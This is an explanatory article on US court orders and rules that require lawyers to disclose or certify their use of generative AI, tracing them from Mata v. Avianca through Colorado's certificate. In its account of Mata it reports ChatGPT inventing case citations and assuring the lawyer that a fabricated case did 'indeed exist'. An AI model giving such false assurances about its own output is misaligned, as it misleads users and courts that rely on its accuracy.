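# Court orders and bar rules on disclosing or certifying the use of AI

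## What a lawyer's signature promises, and how AI tested it

Court rules on AI disclosure and certification govern what lawyers, and people who represent themselves, must tell a court about their use of generative AI, which is software such as ChatGPT that produces text in response to a prompt. Judges in the United States and Canada began issuing these rules in mid-2023, after a New York case in which two lawyers relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Some rules require filers to say whether AI helped prepare a document. Others require them to certify that a person checked the AI's output, or to vouch for every citation however the document was prepared. All of these rules add to the duty lawyers already take on when they sign a court paper, and much of the dispute is about how much they add.

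### Why a false citation is costly

Courts in common-law countries follow earlier decisions, so lawyers cite cases to support their legal arguments. A citation tells the reader where to find the case. For example, "925 F.3d 1339" refers to page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series. Verma (2026) writes in *Is this Citation on Point?* that lawyers who cite a case also represent that it supports their argument.

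A case can be invented in seconds, but showing that it does not exist takes much longer because the searcher has to rule out a misprint, an unpublished decision or a gap in the database. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) observe in *Who Checks the Citations?* that when filers skip this checking, opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges have to do it. The paper reports more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. Such fabrications occurred before chatbots, but rarely.

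### What Rule 11 already certifies

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets the signature duty in federal civil cases. At least one lawyer, or the party if there is no lawyer, must sign every pleading, motion or other paper. No separate oath is necessary. By presenting the paper, the signer certifies that it has no improper purpose, that its factual claims and denials have a basis in evidence, and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a nonfrivolous case for changing the law. The signer certifies this to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances."

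What is reasonable depends on the circumstances. The committee that revised the rule in 1983 wanted a stricter test than good faith, and listed factors a judge might weigh, such as how much time the signer had, whether the signer relied on a client for the facts or on another lawyer, and whether the view of the law was plausible. It told judges to avoid hindsight. The duty also continues after filing, since a lawyer who keeps defending an argument after learning that it has no merit certifies it again. Richmond (2025), in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*, complains that lawyers often sign without thinking about any of this.

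A judge may sanction (penalize) the lawyer, the law firm or the party responsible. The firm shares liability except in unusual circumstances. People without lawyers must meet the same standard, though the judge may allow for their lack of legal advice. A client who has a lawyer cannot be fined for that lawyer's bad legal argument. An opponent can move for sanctions, but must first give the filer 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. The judge can also start the process by issuing an order to show cause, which requires the filer to explain why they should not be sanctioned. The penalty may be no harsher than deterrence requires.

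Rule 11 does not cover discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, but a separate rule imposes a similar signature duty there. State courts have their own versions of Rule 11, and the wording of Tennessee's *Rule 11.02* is nearly identical. As of January 2026, the federal text had not changed since 2007.

### Why chatbots invent cases

A language model learns from a large body of text which words tend to follow which. It can easily learn the regular form of a citation, but nothing about the parties' names predicts the volume and page. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive a minimum error rate after the first stage of training for facts that follow no pattern. It is roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays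 wrong. They argue that later training leaves much of the problem in place because most tests of models give no credit for "I don't know," so a guess scores better than a blank. Lawyers can instead use a tool that first searches a legal database and passes the results to the model. This makes wholly invented cases less likely, but the search may return the wrong passage, or the model may misread the right one. The model may also rely on a real case from the wrong court or period, which *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) distinguishes from fabrication.

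Newer models still produce false citations. Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive default versions of ChatGPT and looked up the more than 8,000 citations they produced. About 25% were false with the early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% with the best release of mid-2024, but the rate rose again to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. These figures count only cases that do not exist or whose name and number do not match, so they leave out real cases that a model misdescribes. Legal database tools also make errors. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, put yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance statutes to two commercial products. Westlaw's tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis's 64%, while answering yes every time would have scored 50%. For case research, *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) cites an earlier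 evaluation of three commercial tools, whose errors included citing real sources for claims those sources did not support.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. Avianca moved the case to federal court in Manhattan, where Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, was not admitted to practice. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the papers from then on, while Schwartz kept doing the legal work. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel.

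Schwartz wanted to argue that an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. His firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he thought was a "super search engine." According to the chat history Judge P. Kevin Castel described in *Mata v. Avianca*, the first prompt produced a general argument with no cases in it. Schwartz then typed requests such as "provide case law" and "show me more cases," and ChatGPT gave him names, citations and excerpts, but never a full decision. LoDuca signed the brief under penalty of perjury and filed it on March 1. He had read it for style but had not looked at any of the cases.

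Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and that the few they had found did not support the points they were cited for. LoDuca passed this reply to Schwartz without reading it, and neither man withdrew anything. Judge Castel also searched for the cases without success, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce nine of the decisions. LoDuca got more time by falsely saying that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. On April 25 LoDuca filed an affidavit, written by Schwartz, with purported copies or excerpts of eight of the decisions. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, at 925 F.3d 1339. It opened as a claim over one man's death and turned into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish." The appeals court that had supposedly decided the case confirmed that it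 was not genuine, and the citation belonged to a different case.

Castel issued an order to show cause on May 4. Only on May 25 did Schwartz admit that the cases came from ChatGPT, and even then he swore that he had used it to "supplement" his research. At the hearing on June 8 he conceded that there had been no other research to supplement, beyond a failed attempt on the firm's own service. He also gave conflicting accounts of why he had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. (It had answered that the case did "indeed exist.")

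Because the judge had started the sanctions proceedings himself, precedent from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, required him to find bad faith and not just carelessness. He found that both men had acted in bad faith. LoDuca had made no inquiry before signing and had lied about the vacation. Schwartz had looked for *Varghese*, failed to find it and kept quiet, which Castel treated as conscious avoidance of the truth. On June 22, 2023, he imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly, and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge falsely named as the author of a fake opinion. Castel counted their remorse, clean records and bad publicity in their favor.

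Courts did not need a rule about AI to punish lawyers for citing fake cases. Castel saw nothing "inherently improper" in using a reliable AI tool, and based the penalty on Rule 11 or, alternatively, on the court's inherent power to punish abuse. A fake opinion is not "existing law," so an argument based on one fails the standard that lawyers already certify by signing. The Second Circuit reasoned similarly in *Park v. Kim* in January 2024, when it referred a lawyer to its grievance panel for citing a nonexistent case from ChatGPT that she had not read. In a passage quoted by the MSBA, Maryland's bar association, the court held that Rule 11 requires lawyers at a minimum to read the authorities they rely on. It added that no AI rule was "necessary to inform a licensed attorney" that her filings must be accurate. *Second Circuit Indicates That Rule 11 Covers Relying on Generative AI*, a column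 from the NDNY FCBA, a federal bar association in upstate New York, highlights that remark.

Grossman, Grimm and Brown (2023), in *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*, conclude that special AI orders are redundant because if Rule 11 does not deter a lawyer, one judge's order is unlikely to. They seem right about punishment, except that Rule 11 may leave some careless lawyers unpunished. Castel wrote that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had owned up early, and that sloppy research alone would have been merely unreasonable. So in the Second Circuit, a careless lawyer who confesses promptly may escape a Rule 11 sanction that the judge initiates. If the opponent initiates it, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw the brief. Professional discipline remains possible, as *Park* shows. The paper's conclusion seems weaker on prevention,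 because Rule 11 penalties come only after somebody has noticed the fake.

### Who makes the rules, and whom they bind

Courts and bar bodies have used several instruments, and they differ in reach.

- **Standing order.** A judge or court applies it to every case before it. It can appear very fast: Judge Brantley Starr in Texas issued the first one on AI three days after the *New York Times* reported on *Mata*.
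- **Local rule.** It binds everyone who files in a particular federal court. A district court adopts one by a majority of its judges, after public notice and comment, and U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's website, notes that it must be consistent with the national rules. Grossman and colleagues prefer this route because comment exposes bad drafting.
- **Statewide rule.** A state's highest court typically makes it, for lawyers and self-represented litigants in the state courts it covers. Some state supreme courts have issued policies instead. The one in Illinois expressly permits AI in court proceedings, with safeguards, according to UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026).
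- **Practice direction.** This is a court's published instruction on procedure to those who appear before it, common in Canada and England. Manitoba and Yukon each issued one on AI in June 2023.
- **Ethics opinion.** A bar committee explains how existing conduct rules apply to lawyers. It is usually advisory, and it does not govern people who represent themselves.

### Five kinds of requirement

Court rules on AI issued in the same form can require different things. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) found that, in New York alone, some judges require disclosure, some require a certificate of independent review, and some require confirmation that filings comply with Rule 11.

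A *disclosure requirement* obliges the filer to tell the court that AI was used, and Manitoba's direction also requires the filer to say how. It is hard to decide what counts as AI use. UNC Law Library points out that Lexis and Westlaw have used AI to rank search results for decades, so a duty to report "any use of AI" could apply to lawyers who have never used a chatbot. Grossman and colleagues also worry that detailed disclosure will expose a lawyer's private preparation of the case, which Rule 11 does not require a signer to reveal.

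In an *AI certification*, the signer states whether AI was used and, if so, that a person checked the output. An *accuracy certification* states that the cited authorities exist and are accurately cited, without saying whether AI was used. One judge in the Southern District of New York, for example, permits AI but requires filers to certify that they "have verified all cited sources for accuracy." *Record-keeping* means saving the prompts, the output and the evidence of checking in case the court asks for them. Schwartz's chat history, for example, let Castel follow the research prompt by prompt. *Prohibition* bars AI from some or all court work. In February 2026, UNC Law Library reported that the Texas Supreme Court would discuss a complete ban.

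In one hypothetical, a tenant's lawyer has a chatbot draft the argument for her brief, citing eight cases. She reads all eight, corrects a page number, and saves the chat and her notes. She attaches a signed statement that every authority exists and is accurately cited, but does not mention the chatbot. In a second hypothetical, she writes the brief herself without AI and attaches the same statement, but has misremembered what one real case decided.

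| Requirement | Chatbot draft, all citations correct | Her own draft, one case misstated |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Fails: no mention of AI | Passes: nothing to disclose |
| AI certification | Fails: her statement omits the AI use | Passes, if she certifies that she used no AI |
| Accuracy certification | Passes | Fails |
| Record-keeping | Passes | Passes: no AI records to keep |
| Prohibition | Fails | Passes |

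The chatbot draft complies with Rule 11. The other draft may not, depending on whether relying on the lawyer's memory was a reasonable inquiry. The judge would probably not spot the problem by looking up the citation, because the case exists. Software is not yet a dependable substitute for reading the case. When Verma kept the right case but changed the cited page, fourteen model configurations caught only 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions. They caught 93% or more when he substituted an unrelated case.

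## Individual federal judges' orders since 2023

### Judge Starr's certificate and the Texas rule that followed

Judge Starr, who sits in Dallas in the Northern District of Texas, posted his order on May 30, 2023. It required lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of the filing or that a person had checked any AI-drafted language against print reporters (the bound volumes of court decisions) or a traditional legal database. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates* reprinted the order that day, when it covered only attorneys. Starr soon added self-represented litigants. Under the revised wording, filers sign when they first appear in the case, so the certification covers briefs they have not yet written.

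The court's template, *Certificate Regarding Judge-Specific Requirements*, has a lawyer certify in one sentence that she will not use AI or that, if she does, a person will check the quotations, citations, paraphrases and legal analysis. A lawyer who signs it as written therefore does not reveal whether she will use AI.

Starr's two reasons were that chatbots "make stuff up," including quotes and citations, and that they may be biased. He wrote that lawyers swear to put their prejudices aside and uphold the law, whereas the software holds "no allegiance to any client." He thought AI was useful for form divorces, discovery requests and predicting a judge's questions, but not for legal briefs. Anyone who believed a tool was reliable enough for briefing could ask his permission and explain why. He would strike any filing from a party who had not filed the certificate. Checking cases in a database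 addresses his first reason better than his second, since it will expose an invented citation but not a slanted argument.

Other judges soon borrowed from his order. Matthew Kacsmaryk, in the same district, adopted the text word for word in late 2023, and the bankruptcy court in western Oklahoma quoted the passage about oaths in its own order.

The Northern District then adopted a rule for all its judges, Local Rule 7.2(f), and a matching rule for criminal cases. The court issued both in *Special Order No. 2-98* (2024) on June 10, after public comment, and they took effect on September 3, 2024. A party filing a brief "prepared using generative artificial intelligence" must disclose this on the first page, under a separate heading. The presiding judge may then ask which parts were prepared using AI. A party who files a brief without the disclosure "certifies that no part of the brief was prepared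 using generative artificial intelligence."

The rule requires lawyers to disclose their use of AI but, unlike Starr's certificate, does not require them to say that anyone checked the output. It also treats the absence of a disclosure on the first page as a certification that no AI was used, so a lawyer who used AI but has never heard of the rule can make a false certification. The special order does not mention individual judges' requirements, so it did not by its own terms replace Starr's. Yeary (2026), in a survey of AI rules for a blog on drug and device litigation, describes the district rule as current.

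A federal judge in Dallas held that the local AI disclosure rule applies only to briefs, so a self-represented man could not have broken it even if he had used AI to write his amended complaint, according to Law360's *Texas AI Disclosure Rule Applies To Briefs, Not Complaints, Judge Says* (2024). In *Wilson v. Kipp Texas* (2025), Judge Ed Kinkeade found that a lawyer had broken the rule by not disclosing that he used AI to prepare a response to a motion for summary judgment. Kinkeade sanctioned him under the local rule and Rule 11, though not for fake case citations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Dallas Attorney Sanctioned For Not Disclosing Generative AI Use* (2025).

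### How other judges' orders diverged

Judge Michael Baylson of Philadelphia issued the second order on June 6, 2023. It covers every kind of "Artificial Intelligence." A filer must disclose that AI "has been used in any way" in preparing a paper and certify that every citation to the law or the record is accurate.

Two days later Judge Stephen Vaden of the Court of International Trade issued an order to protect confidential information. Companies in that court's trade cases hand over business secrets, which the other side's lawyers may see only with the court's permission. Vaden worried that lawyers would type these secrets into a chatbot and that the company running it would keep them. His order covers text drafted with a generative AI program "on the basis of natural language prompts." The filer must name the program, identify the passages, and certify that using it did not disclose confidential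 or business proprietary information to anyone unauthorized. The opponent may then ask the court for whatever relief the facts justify. The order does not require the filer to check citations. Two colleagues, Jane Restani and Claire Kelly, adopted the same terms in March 2024.

Peter Kang, a magistrate judge in the Northern District of California, wrote a much longer order in July 2023. Filers must identify any document whose text they drafted with an AI tool, either in its title, in a table before the text or in a separate notice. Lawyers must be able to show the court, on request, which portions the tool wrote. They must also keep records that prove their compliance, for example "records of all prompts or inquiries" they sent to outside AI tools. His colleague Araceli Martínez-Olguín is stricter: she makes counsel responsible for keeping every prompt and has the lead trial lawyer certify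 personally that AI-generated content is accurate. As Yeary points out, Kang's order does not require a certificate of human proofreading. Kang does warn that failing to double-check an AI-supplied citation is grounds for sanctions. He also will not consider AI-generated exhibits that a party failed to disclose during discovery.

Since April 2024, a one-sentence rule from Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman of Chicago has barred parties from using AI "to draft their memoranda or as authority to support their motions." Two Ohio judges, Michael Newman and Christopher Boyko, go further and ban the use of AI in preparing any filing, though they exempt information from legal search engines and from Google and Bing. They also require lawyers to tell the court immediately if they discover that AI was used in any document in the case, which would include an opponent's brief.

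In mid-2024 the judges of the Western District of North Carolina issued a joint standing order. It requires lawyers to certify with every brief that they did not use AI to help prepare it, according to the summary in Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. Going by that summary, the order differs from Starr's certificate, which offered a second option for people who used AI and checked the result.

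Later orders distinguish more carefully between degrees of use. Judge Vernon Broderick of Manhattan sets two thresholds in his *Individual Rules & Practices in Civil Cases* (2025). Anyone who uses generative AI "in the preparation of" a document must disclose it. Anyone who uses it "in the drafting of" a document must also certify that they independently verified the AI-drafted portions, including all quotations and citations, and that the document complies with Rule 11. The model form on the court's website, *Certificate Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, has three boxes to indicate that the signer reviewed the filing personally, that someone under the signer's supervision did, or that nobody did. The third box carries a note that ticking it admits a violation. The signer must then describe the steps taken to verify the authorities and facts. Few other orders call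 for such a description, which would give a judge something specific to question the lawyer about if a citation turned out to be false.

The bankruptcy court in San Diego announced in *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Filings* (2025) that General Order 210 would apply to all pleadings, motions and papers from January 1, 2026. On the court's form, *Disclosure and Certification on Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), filers name each program they used but do not have to identify the passages it wrote. They also certify that they checked the document using "print reporters, traditional legal databases, or other reliable means outside of AI," so having one chatbot check another's citations is not enough.

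### What counts as using AI

The law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) found that orders differed on whether they covered research, drafting or both, and whether they covered only generative AI or any AI. The table compares the orders by these features and by the tools they expressly exempt.

| Order | Technology | Use covered | Tools exempted by name or type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starr, 2023 | Generative AI | Drafting any filing | None |
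| Northern District of Texas, 2024 | Generative AI | Preparing a brief | None |
| Baylson, 2023 | Any AI | Preparing a filing in any way | None |
| Vaden, 2023 | Generative AI that takes natural-language prompts | Drafting text | None |
| Kang, 2023 | AI tools that create content | Drafting text, creating exhibits | Traditional legal research, spelling, grammar and formatting tools |
| Coleman, 2024 | Any AI | Drafting memoranda, citing AI as authority | None |
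| Broderick, 2025 | Generative AI | Preparation (disclose), drafting (also certify) | AI embedded in legal search engines |
| San Diego bankruptcy court, 2026 | Generative AI | Creating or adding to a paper's content | Typically spelling, grammar and paraphrasing tools |

Most of these orders bind self-represented litigants as well as lawyers. The Eastern District of Missouri addresses self-represented litigants specifically, stating on its website that they may not use any form of generative AI to draft any part of their filings.

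AI assistants inside legal databases are the hardest tools to classify because they both search real cases and write answers. Broderick exempts information that filers gather with them. The *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) from the Denton County District Courts, which are Texas state courts, lists Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research as generative AI, alongside ChatGPT. Kang exempts "traditional" research tools and gives Lexis and Westlaw as examples, but does not say whether the exemption still applies when such a tool adds a chatbot.

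Suppose a lawyer is defending a trucking company against a claim for unpaid overtime. She asks the AI assistant in her database whether drivers who never leave the state are entitled to overtime. The assistant writes three paragraphs and cites five cases. She reads all five, then writes the brief in her own words.

Baylson's order applies because she used AI in preparing the brief, so she must disclose that and certify every citation. The Northern District of Texas rule probably applies too. It defines generative AI as a tool that produces new content in response to a prompt by learning from a large reference database. The assistant fits that definition, and research is part of preparing a brief. If she omits the disclosure from the first page, she risks a false certification. Broderick's exemption covers her, so she need not disclose anything to him. Vaden's and Coleman's orders do not apply,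 because the assistant drafted none of her text and she cites the cases, not the assistant, as her authority. She can sign Starr's template.

Kang's order does not require her to give notice, since she wrote the text herself. But if the assistant is not a "traditional" tool, she should keep her prompts. The San Diego form refers to AI used "in preparing the attached paper," which seems to include her research, but the definition below it focuses on AI that creates the paper's content. Filing the form takes a few minutes, so she would be wise to do it. In North Carolina, she has to find out whether the court counts a database's assistant as AI before she certifies that she used none.

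Now suppose she pastes one of the assistant's paragraphs into the brief. Coleman's order forbids this. Vaden's requires her to name the assistant, mark the paragraph and certify that she disclosed no confidential information. Kang's requires a notice and records. Starr's certificate commits her to having a person check the paragraph, and the San Diego form clearly applies. Under Broderick's rule, she might argue that the paragraph is still "information gathered" from a legal search engine, but it is also AI-drafted text in a filed document, so the safer reading is that she must disclose it and certify that she verified it.

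A lawyer who reads the cases with the same care before each court can still face different requirements, mostly because of single words in the orders such as "preparation," "drafting" and "traditional." In November 2023, the judges of Hawaii's federal court tried to avoid this problem by requiring a declaration for "unverified sources." These include AI-generated briefs and generic briefs that people are paid to write, but lawyers don't need to file the declaration if all their sources are on Westlaw, Lexis or a similar service. This wording addresses the risk of fake authorities more than the technology behind them.

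### How many orders there are

Published totals conflict because trackers count different things. The legal news service Law360, which counts federal standing orders, had found 23 by February 2024, issued by about 2% of the more than 1,600 district and magistrate judges, according to *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*. More than a third of the orders dated from May to July 2023. Law360's *Law Scholars Hope 5th Circuit Decision Deters More AI Rules* reported a total of 28 by June 2024. Law360 counts an order signed by several judges once, and its total includes bans, disclosure requirements and simple reminders that Rule 11 applies.

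Those figures are now too low. Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* listed further orders from the first half of 2025 and referred to "dozens" of federal judges with AI orders or rules. Three of the new orders, from judges in Colorado and Pennsylvania, required certification, while two from Texas only reminded filers of their existing duties.

The fullest current count comes from an online tracker run by the law firm Ropes & Gray. It lists 190 entries under "Requires Disclosure and/or Verification," 479 that suggest cautious use, and five under "Prohibits Use of AI," so outright bans like Coleman's appear to be rare. The tracker covers state and federal courts and includes rulings in individual cases as well as standing orders, so 190 is not the number of federal judges with a disclosure rule.

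### The case against the orders, and the judges' replies

Grossman, Grimm (a retired federal judge) and Brown published the best-known criticism, *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?*, within months of the first orders. They asked whether a lawyer must disclose using Grammarly, a writing assistant, to edit her prose. They also predicted that search engines and word processors would soon include language models, and argued that procedural rules should not need rewriting whenever a new product appears. Later orders support their concerns about definitions. Newman and Boyko exempt Google from their bans, though Google had already begun adding generative AI to its search results in May 2023. The San Diego court typically exempts paraphrasing tools, but chatbots can paraphrase too. A longer list of exemptions makes an order clearer when it is issued, but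 the judge then has more to update.

The paper's objection that the orders duplicate Rule 11 applies most directly to certificates of accuracy. It applies less to the orders of Vaden, who is concerned about confidentiality, and Kang, who wants records. On confidentiality, the paper argues that professional conduct rules already forbid lawyers to put a client's confidences into a public chatbot. Kang also defended his order to Law360 as a way to educate lawyers and people representing themselves, because lawyers facing sanctions kept telling courts that they had not known AI could produce false information. He hopes the order will also help public trust by showing that the court is aware of the issue.

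If ignorance is the problem, heavier penalties will not solve it, and Kang's reply is a good one. But it justifies a warning more than a disclosure duty, and Grossman and colleagues do not object to warnings in standing orders or on court websites. A certificate has one advantage over a warning, because the lawyer has to sign it and so is more likely to have read it.

The critics also expect the orders to discourage lawyers from legitimate uses of AI. Grossman told Law360 that lawyers who must save every prompt will say, "Just don't use it." Martínez-Olguín's order requires the lead trial lawyer to verify AI content personally, but Grossman said that someone else usually checks the citations in big lawsuits. Grimm worried that lawyers would eventually apply the wrong order because some districts had two or three different ones. Judge Gene Pratter of Philadelphia, who required disclosure and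 a certificate covering every citation, replied that lawyers "should be putting their own skin in the game." That answers the complaint about effort but not Grimm's concern, because a conscientious lawyer can still miss one of three orders.

Daniel Linna, who teaches law and technology at Northwestern University, told Law360 that bans on AI take a valuable resource from people who cannot afford a lawyer and do not qualify for legal aid. He suggested that judges use the research tools courts already pay for to check these litigants' citations. Grossman and colleagues share the worry about access to justice, but they see no problem with requiring self-represented litigants to disclose AI help. They compare it to rules in some places that require disclosure when a lawyer has ghostwritten a filing. Pratter defended her own order with the same comparison, but her order also covered lawyers, and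 the critics disagreed with her on that point.

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, proposed the kind of court-wide rule the critics prefer but dropped it in 2024. The Northern District of Texas adopted one, which removes the inconsistency among judges who rely on it but does not define the phrase "prepared using".

Some judges came to agree with the critics. In December 2023, Iain Johnston, a federal judge in northern Illinois, issued an order, listed on the court's website as *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. In it, he cites the Grossman paper and tells anyone using AI to comply with the existing rules. He calls such reminders "unfortunately necessary."

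In June 2023 Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in the same district, ordered filers to disclose which AI tool they had used and how. By August he no longer required them to say how. He withdrew the order almost a year after first issuing it, and told a panel at the American Bar Association's annual meeting in Chicago that it was no longer necessary and was slightly burdensome, Law360 reported. The withdrawal ended only the duty to disclose. The order had said that he would treat a Rule 11 signature, as he had before AI, as a promise that the filer had read every cited case.

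Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a magistrate judge in Colorado, has never issued an order. She instead publishes guidance in which she asks lawyers to check their work, protect confidential information and take responsibility for what they file. In *Between hype and fear* (2026), she explains that she cannot tell whether a filing is accurate from knowing that a lawyer used AI. She fears that a certificate gives false assurance and distracts courts from problems that are harder to see, such as biased framing and deepfakes (fabricated recordings or images). She also expects small firms and people without lawyers to have the hardest time keeping track of different orders.

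Her first argument is strong against a bare disclosure like the one in northern Texas, which gives the judge no information about what the lawyer checked. It is weaker against Broderick's form, where the lawyer must describe how they verified the citations. S. Kato Crews, a district judge in Dominguez Braswell's court, had taken the opposite approach in February 2024, when he began requiring a certificate stating whether AI was used with certain motions, including every opposed motion.

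## Colorado: a certificate on every filing

In December 2025, Nina Wang, who sits in the same Denver court as Crews and Dominguez Braswell, began requiring an AI certificate on every filing. She had already fined lawyers in two cases for citing decisions that did not exist.

### Coomer v. Lindell and the "wrong draft"

Eric Coomer sued MyPillow, its founder Mike Lindell, and the company FrankSpeech for defamation. They had accused him of using his position at Dominion Voting Systems to interfere with the 2020 presidential election. Before the trial, Coomer asked Wang to rule on what evidence the jury could hear. On February 25, 2025, the defendants' lawyers, Christopher Kachouroff and Jennifer DeMaster, filed a brief opposing his request.

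Wang raised the brief's citations at a pretrial conference 55 days later. Her *Order to Show Cause* (2025) identifies nearly thirty defective citations. The brief misquoted some cases, credited others to the wrong court and cited some that did not exist.

Kachouroff gave several explanations before he mentioned AI. He said he might have paraphrased the first misquoted passage and added quotation marks by mistake. When Wang asked why a Kentucky decision appeared as a Colorado one, he said he had left the citation checking to someone else, whom he later identified as DeMaster. He also suggested that the document was a draft. When Wang asked him directly whether generative AI had produced it, he said he had written an outline and a draft himself, "and then we ran it through AI." He admitted he had not checked the citations afterwards.

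Four days after the conference, the two lawyers told Wang that they had filed the wrong version by accident. They submitted what they called the correct one, along with their emails. On Wang's instructions, they also submitted electronic copies of the drafts. In her *Order* (2025) of July 7, Wang compared these submissions with the court's electronic filing data.

The afternoon before the filing, DeMaster had emailed Kachouroff a document labeled "final revisions" and a Westlaw citation report. Kachouroff swore that he had printed the final version and reviewed it closely. But the emailed document was substantially the same as the filed brief and cited three of the same nonexistent cases. Nothing in the lawyers' emails showed that the "correct" version existed then. The caption of the "correct" version named the court as the "District of Cite District," a mistake absent from the supposedly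 earlier drafts. Notes attached to it dated the final changes to April 24 and 25, after Wang had issued her order to show cause. It still contained two errors that she had not mentioned at the conference, and some that she had.

DeMaster's sworn statement further damaged the defense. She recalled that before they filed, Kachouroff told her some citations were probably "from AI drafts" and that he wanted them deleted. Kachouroff had called the brief a departure from his usual practice, but Wang noted that the same lawyers had also cited nonexistent cases in Wisconsin and had just filed corrections there.

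Wang did not believe the correct version had been ready to file. She found that both lawyers had violated Rule 11 by unreasonably certifying that existing law supported their arguments. She added that a lawyer who relies blindly on a colleague may be improperly delegating a duty that Rule 11 makes personal. She fined Kachouroff and his firm $3,000 jointly, and DeMaster another $3,000. Although she had started the proceedings herself, she tested only whether the lawyers had acted reasonably. Castel had to require bad faith in *Mata*, so a careless lawyer has less protection in Wang's court than in New York.

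### From two sanctions to a standing order

Sara Green, the lawyer in the second case, represented airport workers who were claiming overtime from a Colorado county. According to Wang's *Order* (2025) in *Lewis v. Eagle County Government*, the county's lawyer could not find four of the cases cited in Green's amended complaint and asked for copies. Green replied that they existed but did "not belong in this complaint," and sent none. At a hearing on November 3, she denied under oath that she had used AI.

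According to Ropes & Gray's tracker, Wang wrote that the errors "bear the hallmarks" of generative AI. She did not need to determine where they came from, because citing four nonexistent cases was enough to violate Rule 11. On November 14 she fined Green and her firm $3,000 and awarded attorney's fees to the county.

Wang's *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect on December 1, seventeen days later. It gives no reasons. In effect, it requires everyone who drafts a filing to answer, in advance and in writing, the question she had put to Kachouroff and Green.

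The order has four main requirements:

- Every filing must include a certificate on "the use, or non-use, of generative AI" in preparing it.
- Everyone who contributed to the drafting must sign.
- If AI helped with any of the drafting, each signer must certify that the filer or another person reviewed the AI-drafted language for accuracy. This applies even if someone later edited that language.
- In that case, each signer must also certify that all legal citations refer to real authorities.

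The certificate does not count toward page limits. If it is missing, Wang may strike the filing without considering its substance, but the filer may submit a corrected one. Crews and Susan Prose, a magistrate judge in the same court, use similar wording but say they will strike filings that lack the certificate. They also name traditional legal databases as a means of checking, while Wang does not specify a method.

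A filer who used no AI only has to state that and, unlike one who used AI, does not have to certify anything about the citations. The order points out that Rule 11 still applies to both.

### Three lawyers, a paralegal and one chatbot

Suppose a partner outlines a motion and edits the draft. One associate writes the legal argument and has ChatGPT draft two of its paragraphs. A second associate writes the statement of facts without AI, and a paralegal writes a short history of the case from the court's docket.

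All four contributed to the drafting, so all four must sign the certificate. Under Rule 11, one lawyer's signature would be enough. If the paralegal had only assembled the exhibits, she probably would not have to sign. The answer is less clear if she had only corrected the citations, because the order does not define "drafting".

The order includes two sample certificates. In the first, counsel certify that generative AI "was not used to draft this filing." The second associate did not use AI, but she cannot sign this sample because it refers to the whole filing, not just her part. Instead, she has to certify that somebody reviewed ChatGPT's paragraphs and that the citations throughout the motion are real. One person's review is sufficient, so she does not have to do it herself, but she has to confirm that it happened. The first associate therefore has to tell the others that she used ChatGPT,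 and the partner would be wise to ask everyone before the motion goes out.

The team could write:

> The undersigned certify that generative AI was used to draft part of this motion, that one of us personally reviewed all AI-drafted language for accuracy, and that all legal citations refer to actual authorities.

The first sample covers everything in the order's operative text. The second also names ChatGPT as the program, states that counsel of record manually reviewed every authority, and records that the client "was/were advised of and consented to such use." The operative text requires none of these additions, and the order describes the samples as illustrations. A lawyer who copies the second sample without asking the client would be making a false statement that the order does not require.

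The consent language probably reflects *Coomer*. Wang had ordered the lawyers to explain whether their clients knew about and approved the use of AI. Kachouroff confirmed that he had not told them, and Wang declined to sanction Lindell and the companies for that reason. A client who has consented in writing could not argue that they didn't know, although Rule 11 would still bar the court from fining the client for the lawyer's bad legal argument.

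The wording is less clear about research. If the associate had asked ChatGPT only to suggest cases and had written the argument herself, she could truthfully sign the first sample, because AI drafted nothing. But the order's opening sentence covers AI used "in preparing" the filing, so it would be safest for her to state that she used AI for research but not for drafting.

### A false assurance in Berg v. United Airlines

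Nonnie Berg, who was representing herself in a discrimination suit against United Airlines, filed two more motions in early 2026 after several warnings about hallucinated citations. One had no AI certificate. The other included an "AI disclosure" in which she said she had used AI but had reviewed the document for "accuracy and completeness."

Wang's *Minute Order* of February 6, 2026, identified two nonexistent cases in the second motion and a real one that Berg had misrepresented. Berg had also cited a local rule as allowing extensions for people with disabilities, when it regulates recording devices in courthouses. The disclosure had not prevented any of these errors, but it gave Wang a specific assurance to compare with the motion, and she pointed out the contradiction.

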